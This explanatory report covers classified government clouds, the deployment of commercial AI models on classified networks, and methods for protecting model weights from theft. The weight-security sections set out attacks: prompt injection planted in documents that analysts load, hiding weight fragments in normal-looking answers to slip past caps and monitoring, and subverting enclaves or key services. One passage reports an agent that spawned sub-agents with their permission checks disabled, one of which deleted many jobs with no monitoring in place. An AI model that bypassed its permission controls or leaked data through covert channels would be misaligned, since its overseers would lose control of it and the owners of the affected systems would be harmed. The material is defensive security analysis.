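No agency regularly publishes the number of people who use classified clouds, but the number of people with clearances sets an upper limit. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 4 million people eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s. A little under 3 million of them had access, and well over 1 million were eligible for Top Secret. The totals include many soldiers and contractors who rarely log in to a classified computer.

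After a huge leak drew attention to the Secret network in 2010, press estimates of how many people could access it ranged from half a million to more than 3 million. A fair guess today is that Secret networks have about 1 million regular users and Top Secret networks have a few hundred thousand. The number of users may be growing slightly, because AWS now sells access to its Secret cloud to cleared private companies as well as agencies. Even if all 4 million eligible people were regular users, ChatGPT would have 300 times as many weekly users.

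Need-to-know is already hard to enforce among a few million people. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports from Secret-level systems and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them in 2010. Manning had a clearance and a job that required the network. Agencies had shared more with each other after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so an analyst studying militias around Baghdad could also read diplomatic reports from embassies on other continents. Analysts still formally needed a need-to-know for each document, but the network did little to enforce this. Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, also obtained material that officials said he should not have been able to access.

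The cloud gave agencies better tools for this problem. Nextgov reported that administrators can grant access based on each person's identity, and that the system records all activity for security staff to analyze almost immediately. A shared system can therefore serve 17 agencies while showing each analyst only certain files. These controls work because the secrets are separate documents, and an administrator can grant or remove access to each one.

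### Classified clouds and frontier AI side by side

The figures below come from different years and measure slightly different things, but most of the gaps are too large for that to matter.

| | Classified government clouds | Frontier AI operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Not published; Amazon plans nearly 1.3 gigawatts more, including unclassified regions | 946 megawatts at the largest single site |
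| Sites | Four Amazon regions, plus those of its competitors; all in accredited buildings | Rented and owned data centers, often in several countries; 20 buildings in the illustrative tally |
| Users | Probably 1 to 2 million; at most about 4 million | 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT |
| Staff eligibility | Cleared US citizens, including maintenance workers | Ordinary hiring, with staff of many nationalities |
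| Time to change software | Months to approve a new service; routine patches sooner | A new model about every two months; other code changes daily |

Classified and commercial clouds are closest in power, at least on paper. The government could buy enough chips to run a frontier model at commercial scale if it were willing to pay. Money would do less to close the gap in users, since clearing a thousand times as many people would defeat the purpose of clearances. The gap in how fast software changes is somewhere in between. More assessors and better automation could shorten an approval, but the government would still need time to examine a new service before trusting it with secrets.

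### The software in a classified cloud is not the secret

The secrets these regions protect are the agencies' own data, such as intelligence reports, satellite images and war plans. The software that stores and searches this data is mostly the same commercial software that banks and online shops use, and a foreign intelligence service can rent it from Amazon for a few dollars.

The government wanted its classified clouds to be copies of widely used commercial ones. Under the Intelligence Community draft, a company could compete for C2E only if it had sold public cloud services for more than three years, had earned at least $250 million from them in the past year, and was running at least 100,000 virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) in its public cloud at the same time. Officials believed that buying a widely used product would let them grow faster and benefit from commercial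 improvements. Public customers find many of the faults before the software reaches a spy agency. The engineers who write it do not need clearances, so the government has to vet only the much smaller group that runs the classified copy.

If the weights were classified, most of these advantages would disappear. A company could no longer test the weights on the public cloud and then copy them inside. It would have to train, test and repair the model behind the air gap, so researchers and engineers who now need no clearance would need one. It would also have less software to work with, because it could use only what cleared staff could build or bring in.

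Data would also have to move differently. A one-way transfer system suits a classified cloud because software has to come in and secrets have to stay inside. A public chatbot running on secret weights would have to send billions of answers a day to uncleared people. The government could declare the answers unclassified, but it would then need an outward connection that let them through while keeping the weights in, which is the kind of connection that operators of classified networks try to avoid.

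The company also could not divide the weights among sites the way a cloud divides its customers' files, because every site that serves a model needs all of its weights. A thief who defeats the defenses at one site therefore gets the complete file.

A classified region can still hold secret software. Agencies already run their own sensitive programs on these clouds, which protect them like any other customer's files. An agency could store classified weights there in the same way and let its cleared staff query the model. This works because the model's users, unlike the general public, are already inside the air gap.

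## What happens when a commercial model is moved onto a classified network?

US agencies began loading commercial AI models onto classified networks in 2024. Someone has to carry the weights in, run them without a connection to the developer, and replace them when a better model comes out. Agencies and companies have divided these jobs differently in each deployment. The division affects how far the classified copy falls behind the public one and how much the developer can see.

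### GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had installed a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. The model ran on an isolated network in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, though the agencies still had to test and approve it. Microsoft did not explain how it moved the weights onto that network.

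Microsoft kept the model static, so it could read files that analysts supplied but could not learn from them. Otherwise, one analyst's secrets might have appeared in an answer to another. But a static model improves only when someone replaces it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, 14 months before the agencies received it. About a week after Microsoft's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o.

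### o3 goes to Los Alamos

The best-documented delivery of weights was to New Mexico's Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it and Microsoft would install "o1 or another o-series model" on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. By the time of the delivery, OpenAI had a newer model, o3, released to the public in April 2025.

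According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI brought the o3 weights to the laboratory that May in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. Scientists first used the model for general research, and in August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons work. If Vox has the order right, the machine was not yet on a classified network when the weights arrived, so the guards were protecting OpenAI's trade secret.

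Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that o3 was running on the classified network for its own researchers and those of Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other main nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, o3 had been public for four months, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. The briefcases account for little of this delay, since they arrived within about six weeks of o3's public release.

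Venado belongs to the laboratory and has no connection to the internet, so OpenAI cannot monitor how the model is used there or send a new version over the internet. Venado has 2,560 chips suited to running AI models, but it also has to run weapons simulations. If each copy of the model needed 72 chips, as in the earlier example of a public service, Venado could hold 35 copies, compared with about 3,500 in that example.

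Vox reports that moving the machine cut off several unclassified research projects, which was a major reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers for 2026. One would be for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

### Claude Gov and what its developer can see

In late 2024 Anthropic made its Claude model available for data classified up to Secret on a platform from Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to the military. Scientific American says that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. Microsoft had installed GPT-4 several months earlier, so the claim probably depends on when the agencies approved GPT-4 for real work.

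The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic designed the models based on feedback from government users and limits access to people who work in classified environments, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). A person familiar with the models told Nextgov/FCW that they could run at the Top Secret level (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

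A lawsuit later made the arrangement unusually public. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop them, the administration designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for foreign adversaries, and ordered agencies to stop using its products. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found these actions unlawful in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which also listed the undisputed facts.

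Anthropic monitors the use of its commercial models in real time and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor. It gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Because Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, it has to rely on the contract rather than technical controls to enforce its limits on use.

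The government had justified the designation partly by asserting that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, but it dropped that argument during the case. In a sworn statement quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, wrote that the company had never been able to stop Claude, alter it or shut off access during military operations. Anthropic also said that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios's *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Military officials can therefore inspect and refuse an update, whereas Anthropic can replace a model on its own servers whenever it likes.

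These limits protect the government from interference by its supplier, but they also remove a safety check. Anthropic will learn that a user on the classified network has tried to misuse Claude, or that Claude has behaved badly, only if someone inside reports it. The company also cannot delete its weights when a contract ends, so it has to trust the government and Palantir to do so.

Claude Gov is a separate product with no exact public counterpart, so it is hard to say how far it trails the public models. The slowest known step was Anthropic's 18-month wait for the company clearance that lets it support Top Secret projects. A developer that releases a model every two months would release nine in that time, but it needs this clearance only once.

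### Eight companies in May 2026

The Pentagon responded to the dispute by looking for more suppliers. On May 1, 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies would provide their AI on Impact Level 6 (Secret) networks and on more sensitive networks semi-officially labeled Impact Level 7.

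When the Pentagon announced that it had cleared eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks, many had not yet done so. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still settling contract details, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had permission to operate on the networks yet (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

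The companies also have different roles. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run classified clouds that can run other companies' models. OpenAI and Google supply models whose weights they keep private. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the group also included suppliers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia, for example, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Classified handling cannot keep an open model's weights secret, so an agency that installs one behind an air gap protects only its own data.

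OpenAI has published more of its terms than the others. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026), the Pentagon may use its models only through a cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety software around them, including classifiers (small programs that look for forbidden uses). Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can still monitor use because its own staff work inside the classified network, but it cannot expand this monitoring as freely as its public monitoring, because everyone who sees the prompts needs a clearance. Updates to the classifiers also have to cross the air gap along with the weights.

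OpenAI argues that these terms give it more control than Anthropic had, but the deployment is secret, so outsiders cannot check how well the controls work. The Pentagon has also sought a less restrictive model. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published a contract document that called for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told Biddle that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement.

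In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said on September 10 that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work from Claude to other suppliers, including everything on Maven, Palantir's military targeting and intelligence system. He expected to finish by the end of the month. President Trump had set a six-month deadline on February 27, so the Pentagon was already two weeks late. In May, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* had reported that military users were slow to give up Claude and that many in government thought it better than its rivals.

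Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found the Grok models much faster than both. He had an interest in presenting the change as a success, but his remarks show that new commercial models reached classified users within months of the agreements.

### GenAI.mil and the 30-day target

The Pentagon has moved much faster on unclassified networks. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial models for sensitive but unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini. It had 1.3 million users within five months, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly 1.7 million by early July. That is more than half of the department's 3 million military and civilian personnel. The Pentagon has not released a comparable number for the models on its classified networks.

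GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data, so its users do not need a Secret clearance or a classified terminal. Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, told Federal News Network that the department wanted to make it available to anyone with a Common Access Card, the standard military identity card. He also wanted to extend the platform to Levels 6 and 7, which would let many of the same people use it for classified work, but only from approved rooms and networks.

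In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy with a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange deliveries to meet that target and made it a main criterion for buying models. He also created a board that meets monthly to remove bureaucratic obstacles, including slow authorizations to operate. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

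The order set a standard for future purchases but did not penalize the department for missing it. There appears to be no public record of how long each new model has taken since then, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has met the standard on classified networks. The evidence from GenAI.mil is discouraging. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed in early February to add ChatGPT to the platform (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). As of June, OpenAI planned to launch it in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on August 31, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing.

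This was the first installation of a new product, and later updates to ChatGPT may go faster. But the installation took almost seven months on a network that holds no classified data, more than three times as long as leading companies now take to release a new model.

Government users can lag even when they have a recent model. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official connect other software to the model, build agents or use it inside an email inbox. The Pentagon says users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, so it and the official probably mean different things by "agent". The official's view is one anonymous opinion, but it points to a problem that a 30-day rule for models would not fix, because much of a model's usefulness now comes from the tools around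 it, and each tool also needs approval.

The government can get a model before the public does. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model before its general release, despite the administration's ban. A developer can give an agency a model while it is still testing the public version. The delays therefore come mainly from approval and installation, and an agency that wants a model badly enough may get it early.

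### What the classified network protects

Most of these deployments protect users' prompts and documents and the model's answers, just as a classified cloud protects an agency's files. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, argues for air-gapped AI to protect this kind of data. It warns that a cloud company can see its customers' questions, and cites Samsung's leak of its own source code through ChatGPT. This argument would be just as strong if the weights were public.

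A classified network does little to keep a commercial model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, because its strong protection covers only the copy stored there. Moving the model onto the network also creates another copy to guard. While o3 ran on Venado, OpenAI was serving the same model to the public from its ordinary data centers, so a thief who wanted o3 would have had no reason to break into a nuclear weapons laboratory.

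Using the same model as the public also carries a risk for the agency. An opponent can test the public version for weeks, find wording that misleads it, and plant that wording in a document an analyst is likely to load. The air gap does not stop this attack, because the analyst brings the document inside. A government version with different training may resist some of these inputs, but probably not all.

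The case for keeping Claude Gov's weights secret is stronger than for o3's, because the public uses o3's weights but not Claude Gov's. A government version that refuses fewer requests would also be more dangerous if stolen. But if Anthropic trains Claude Gov on its ordinary systems before delivery, the company's own copy may be the most exposed to theft.

### When the model itself becomes secret

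Asking a model about a secret document does not change the weights. The chips hold the document in working memory while the model generates the answer, so the agency has to protect that memory, the answer and any log the system keeps. If the agency connects the model to a searchable library of secret files, it has to protect the library as well. It could delete all of these and still have the same commercial weights it started with.

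Further training is different because it changes the weights. If an agency trains a commercial model on thousands of intelligence reports, the new weights meet the ownership test that ordinary commercial weights fail, because they were produced for the government. If the weights retain parts of the reports, the rules for derivative classification apply. No official has to make a new classification decision, but whoever does the training must carry over the reports' markings. If the reports' classifications expire on different dates, the latest date applies.

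It is harder to determine whether the weights contain the information. A model is more likely to memorize a passage it sees many times, and a single report among millions may leave nothing recoverable. Testers can ask the model for the secrets, but if they fail, a cleverer question might still succeed. The cautious course is to handle the model at the classification level of the most secret document in its training data.

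The rules for nuclear weapons data leave less room for judgment. Information about weapon design is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, and that status does not expire automatically. Vox reports that Los Alamos now uses the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests as training data for AI. The laboratory may be training specialized scientific models rather than o3, but any weights that retain the test results would also be Restricted Data.

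Such a model could return to public service only if an official declassified it. Officials can black out the sensitive lines of a secret report before releasing it, but they can't do the same to a model, because training spreads what it learns across many of the weights. Researchers have tried to make models forget particular facts, but others have often recovered those facts with further training or different questions. A public release would let hundreds of millions of people look for any secrets that remained, and the company could not withdraw an answer once someone had seen it.

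The developer still has the original checkpoint outside the classified network and can keep selling and improving it, so it does not need the secret version back. However, it does not get whatever the model learned on the network. The agency can limit how much becomes secret by leaving the commercial weights unchanged and storing the results of its training in a small separate file, often called an adapter. The adapter is classified, and so is the model when it runs with the adapter.

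An adapter works properly only with the checkpoint it was trained on. When the developer releases a better model, the agency has to bring in the new weights, repeat the training on classified computers with cleared staff, and test the result again. If it cannot do this every few months, it has to choose between using a newer model without the classified training and keeping the older one.

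## Can millions use a model whose weights almost nobody can reach?

A classified network keeps the model's weights and its users behind the same barrier. A public service needs a barrier between the users and the weights, so that anyone can query the model without almost anyone being able to copy its weights.

The best argument that this is possible is that users need only the model's answers, which do not contain the weights. A company could apply need-to-know to the weights file, much as an agency does to a compartment. Only the few people whose work requires reading the file would have access, and the service would stay open to everyone else. In the earlier tally, 50 employees could obtain the file of a model with 1 billion weekly users. Adding 100 million users would require more chips and technicians, but no more people who can read the weights.

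A company can also cut off someone's access to a model, but it cannot take back stolen weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a software flaw in April 2026 to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models. They had access to one, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached any weights.

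The same weights can serve customers with different privileges. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with filters that block more requests. The company sells Fable 5 generally and offers Mythos 5 by invitation, and neither group of customers needs a copy of the weights.

The weak point in this argument is the machine that answers users' questions, because it has to hold the weights in readable form while it exchanges data with strangers.

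### The comparison with cipher machines

Militaries faced a similar problem with cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only a receiver with the same settings can read them. A large military needs these machines at many headquarters and on many ships, and it will lose some. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in France, argued that a cipher system should rely on a small secret key that users can easily change, so that it stays secure even if the enemy has the equipment. Germany issued tens of thousands of Enigma machines before and during the Second World War and changed their settings daily for most of the war. Allied codebreakers knew how the machine worked but still had to find each day's settings.

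In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, a Navy intelligence ship, with several cipher machines on board. The Navy could issue new keys, which should have contained the damage. But John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had been selling key lists to the Soviet Union since late 1967, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. An enemy with both the machines and the keys could read the messages.

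In an AI service, the public website corresponds to the widely issued machine and the weights correspond to the key. The comparison supports the idea that millions can use a system built around a secret, but weights differ from keys in three ways that matter:

- **Size.** A month of Enigma settings fit on a sheet of paper, while the weights of a large model fill terabytes. This helps the defender.
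- **Exposure.** An operator could lock the key sheet away after setting the machine. Thousands of chips have to read the weights for every word they produce.
- **Replacement.** A new key list costs little and makes the stolen one useless for later messages. A new model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and the stolen model still works.

Encryption recovers part of the advantage. A company can encrypt the weights with a key of a few dozen bytes and store the encrypted file almost anywhere. But the chips need decrypted weights to run the model, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. The defenses below are therefore meant to control who can obtain the key, which programs can access the decrypted weights, and how fast data can leave.

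### Two-person approval and allow-listed code

Under two-person approval, the system grants an engineer access to the weights only if another employee approves the request, so bribing one employee or taking over one account is not enough to get the file. A risk report Anthropic published in February 2026 describes related checks. Employees must log in with a physical security key from a company-managed device, and users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so stolen credentials should not work on the thief's own computer.

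The approver makes something like a need-to-know judgment, and the protection depends on how carefully they make it. Someone who gets dozens of requests a day from trusted colleagues may start approving them without reading them. Two employees who work for the same foreign intelligence service could approve each other's requests.

People also cannot approve every use of the weights by machines. In the earlier tally, about 3,500 sets of chips must load the new file at each release. Finishing in a day would mean starting more than two loads a minute. Staff can instead approve the loading program and let it run on its own.

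An allow-list enforces that kind of decision. Engineers compute a fingerprint of each approved program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The computer refuses to run any program whose fingerprint is not on the list. Anthropic uses this method on employees' devices, where it can stop malicious software however it arrives. The servers that hold the weights need far fewer programs, so their list could be shorter. But an ordinary server's administrators could switch the check off, and in a rented data center they work for another company.

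### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing makes the hardware enforce the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design in which a cloud company runs a model without being able to read the weights. Pattern Labs is a security firm that has since renamed itself Irregular. The design relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It works as follows:

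1. The AI company encrypts the weights and places the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. Engineers write a small program that loads and runs the model. The AI company and the cloud company both inspect the code, and each builds the program independently to confirm that the finished version matches it. They record its fingerprint.
3. When a server starts the program inside an enclave, the hardware measures the program's fingerprint and signs a statement of it. This is the attestation. The statement also carries a new public key, which lets anyone lock a message that only this enclave can open.
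4. The enclave sends the statement to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If both are correct, the service locks the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips, which need protections of their own. The chips must also disable the debugging tools that would let an operator look inside.
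6. The program accepts questions and returns answers. The inspectors have checked that it never sends out the weights.

An administrator who copies the server's storage gets only encrypted weights, and replacing the program doesn't give the administrator the key to decrypt them. The user's question can be protected in the same way if the user's device checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it.

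This design could ease the conflict between frequent releases and slow official approvals. According to the paper, a well-designed enclave program could run many models and might rarely need to change. An official could examine the program once and treat each new checkpoint as data. The benefit would shrink if engineers kept revising the program to make the model faster, because each revision has a new fingerprint.

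The key service becomes the most sensitive part of the system. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the AI company's administrator account could edit its rules and authorize themselves. The AI company could instead run its own service, which is hard to build securely, or put the key service inside an enclave. RAND's study effectively requires an enclave at SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to withstand state attackers.

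Attackers can also exploit old versions of the program. If engineers retire a version because of a flaw, they also have to revoke its access to the key. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, obtain a genuine attestation, and use the flaw to reach the decrypted weights.

Hardware that supports confidential computing is spreading. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the company's last three generations of AI chips. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so the links between them need protection too, a problem that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set aside. VentureBeat describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 AI chips.

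*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an essay written after November 2025, reports that Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and a thief can target whichever chips are least protected. Confidential computing also slows a model's answers, and Jain and colleagues say that most models still run without it.

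### How long a bandwidth cap delays a thief

A bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave a system each second, whichever program sends it, as a precaution in case the other defenses fail. The proposed standard for SL5 also uses caps. The cap has to sit in equipment outside the machines that run the model, since a thief who controls those machines could otherwise remove it. A serving site has no reason to send the weights out, so the cap can apply to outgoing data alone and let new checkpoints arrive at full speed.

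The delay follows from a simple formula:

time to leak = size of the weights ÷ (compression × cap)

At a cap of 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to copy out a 2-terabyte file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker could first compress some models about 16-fold with little lasting loss of ability, which would cut the time to about a day and a half. The thief would gain less if the company had already compressed the file to serve the model cheaply.

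A cap of 1 megabyte per second would be very restrictive for a popular service. Suppose a million people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second. If the system sends each token as a number of about 2 bytes, the answers take up about 100 megabytes per second. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would also let out 2 terabytes of weights in about five and a half hours, so a single cap for the whole service would achieve almost nothing.

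The company could instead divide the service into units of 1,000 streams, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. Each unit needs to send only 100 kilobytes per second.

| Streams sharing one cap | Cap | Time to leak 2 terabytes | Time with 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 35 hours |
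| 1,000 | 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 14 days |

If the company replaces its checkpoint every two months, a thief who needs 231 days to copy the file would have about a quarter of it when the new version arrived, and pieces of the two versions would not fit together. A thief who needs only 14 days could copy the whole file before it was replaced.

This protection means guarding 1,000 units instead of one. All of them hold the same weights, so a thief can take a different piece from each. Someone who controls ten units can again copy all the weights in 23 days, or 35 hours with compression, and someone who controls all 1,000 can do it in the original five and a half hours. Small units therefore help most against an attacker who has to break into each one separately, for example by tampering with equipment in a particular building, and much less against one who exploits a flaw in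 the software that every unit runs.

### Do the traffic assumptions hold?

Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates 10 pages of text a day, at 500 words a page, which they say is roughly in line with use of GPT-4 in 2024. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 6,700 tokens. A million streams running around the clock would produce 4.3 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 650 million such users. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, only some of whom use it on a given day, so a million streams is a reasonable scale for one of the largest services. The number of streams needed at the busiest hour would be higher than the average, and people who leave AI agents writing code all day use far more than 10 pages.

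The figure of 2 bytes per token is optimistic. Commercial services often send each fragment of an answer in a separate message with labels attached, and this packaging can take up many times more space than the text. To reach 2 bytes, the company would have to send only token numbers through the cap and add the packaging outside it. Logs and safety monitoring data also count toward the cap if they leave the unit.

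Images are harder to accommodate. A day's text for the average user is about 13 kilobytes, while a single image might be a megabyte. Allowing one image per user per day would raise the cap about 75-fold and cut the 231 days to three. A company could avoid this by generating images with a separate, less dangerous model whose weights need less protection.

In one respect, the table underestimates how long a theft would take, because it assumes the thief fills the whole connection with weights. That would leave no room for answers, and users would complain within minutes. Brown and colleagues instead consider a thief who opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. If the thief could use only a tenth of the unit's outgoing data, copying the weights would take more than six years instead of 231 days, and even the compressed file would take about five months.

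A company can make it harder to hide data in a model's answers by checking them. A model's next word depends on its weights, the preceding text and a random choice. If the company records the random choice, a second machine can repeat the calculation and flag words that the model would not have produced. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service came from a specific set of weights. The second machine also has to hold the weights, so it needs the same protection as the other machines that hold them.

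Delaying a theft helps only if somebody notices it. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of success by assuming a fixed daily chance of detection. If that chance is 1%, a theft lasting 231 days succeeds about 10% of the time, but one lasting 14 days succeeds 86% of the time. The cap and the security team therefore have to improve together.

### What the companies say they use

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, announced more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is Anthropic's label for its stricter protections, designed mainly for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The measures included two-person approval for access to weights, allow-lists and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. Security systems could also block suspicious traffic. Anthropic said it hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief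 would struggle to copy the weights before being detected, which implies they were not yet that low.

The February 2026 risk report lists ten notable measures, including all three of these but not confidential computing. The public descriptions of the caps give no numbers, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for Anthropic's real service. According to rud.is, the August edition also lists ten measures and withholds caveats about six. Anthropic also says there that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet protect its weights against the most capable state attackers.

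In October, Anthropic said it planned to run models for use in isolated environments in the near future. It also added goals for the physical security of data centers, because it is building more of its own.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes similar controls for unreleased weights. The company encrypts them in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and logs activity. It limits how quickly staff can draw on model parameters and blocks most outgoing connections by default. The list is explicitly incomplete and does not mention encryption while the model is running. OpenAI had proposed such encryption in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reported its idea of keeping weights encrypted until they reached a verified chip.

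OpenAI has also given a rare public indication of how much isolation disrupts development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company separated risky research programs from the internet and from each other after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in August many other jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new environment. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays". It was mainly worried about what its own models might do, but the same separation would slow an intruder.

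Google DeepMind has raised its target since the Institute for Progress criticized it for planning only SL2. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, says the company now aims for "Security Level 2+" against misuse, which adds measures against insiders and well-funded groups without state backing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept weaker protection if it matches what rivals apply to similar models, or if the company judges that publishing the weights would do more good than harm.

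All three companies therefore describe defenses that would stop many criminals. But the compatibility argument needs weights that are readable only inside verified hardware behind a tight cap, and that combination is still mostly a design. Companies that have deployed protected hardware for AI have mainly advertised it as privacy for users. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of this kind, notes that outsiders cannot inspect Google's version and that Anthropic published a general description but no software that others could run.

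### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing replaces trust in the cloud company's staff with trust in the chip and its manufacturer. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says the security record of such hardware is not "particularly strong". Researchers kept finding new ways to extract data from processors for years after the first major flaws of this type became public. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways the hardware could fail. A flaw might let one program read another's protected memory. An attacker might steal the secret key that signs attestations, then forge one for a malicious program and obtain the decryption key. A supplier might deliver equipment that someone has already altered.

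Physical access is especially hard to defend against. Jain and colleagues point out that Nvidia's technology controls which programs can read the AI chip's memory but does not encrypt the contents, because decrypting the weights at every step would be too slow. Someone who can attach instruments to the chip may be able to read the weights directly. They could also carry out a drive containing the weights, which a bandwidth cap would not prevent. Encrypting the drive makes it useless without the key, but does not protect the weights in a running chip's memory.

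Traditional classified handling adds guards, searches and cleared technicians, which address the physical attacks that cryptography defends against poorly. A company would need them in all 20 buildings of the illustrative service, including those that other firms own.

### The people who write the permitted code

If only approved programs can access the weights, the people who decide which programs are approved become as powerful as those who used to hold the file. An engineer could add a few lines that leak the weights slowly through ordinary answers. An attacker who controls the computer that builds the program could insert the same lines after the inspectors have read the code, and the key service would accept the result if its fingerprint went on the approved list. Comparing independent builds catches this tampering, since the versions would not match, but it does not catch a flaw that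 the inspectors missed in the original code. The program also relies on other people's software libraries, any of which could contain a flaw.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key service's rules can, in effect, decrypt the model. That person does not need to touch the program. The group of people who must be trusted is therefore larger than the group with access to the weights, although it could still be small enough for a compartment.

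Anthropic does not claim that its current protections stop such people. ASL-3 is not meant to resist "sophisticated insiders," whom Anthropic's February report defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In the illustrative company, that would cover the 50 employees who can obtain the file and probably many of the 500 who can start jobs that use it. A need-to-know rule would govern these people.

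Software agents add to the problem. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, it created more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring system covered these agents, and the company learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. Copying data would have left much less obvious evidence. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls that would probably have prevented it.

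### Copying the model through its answers

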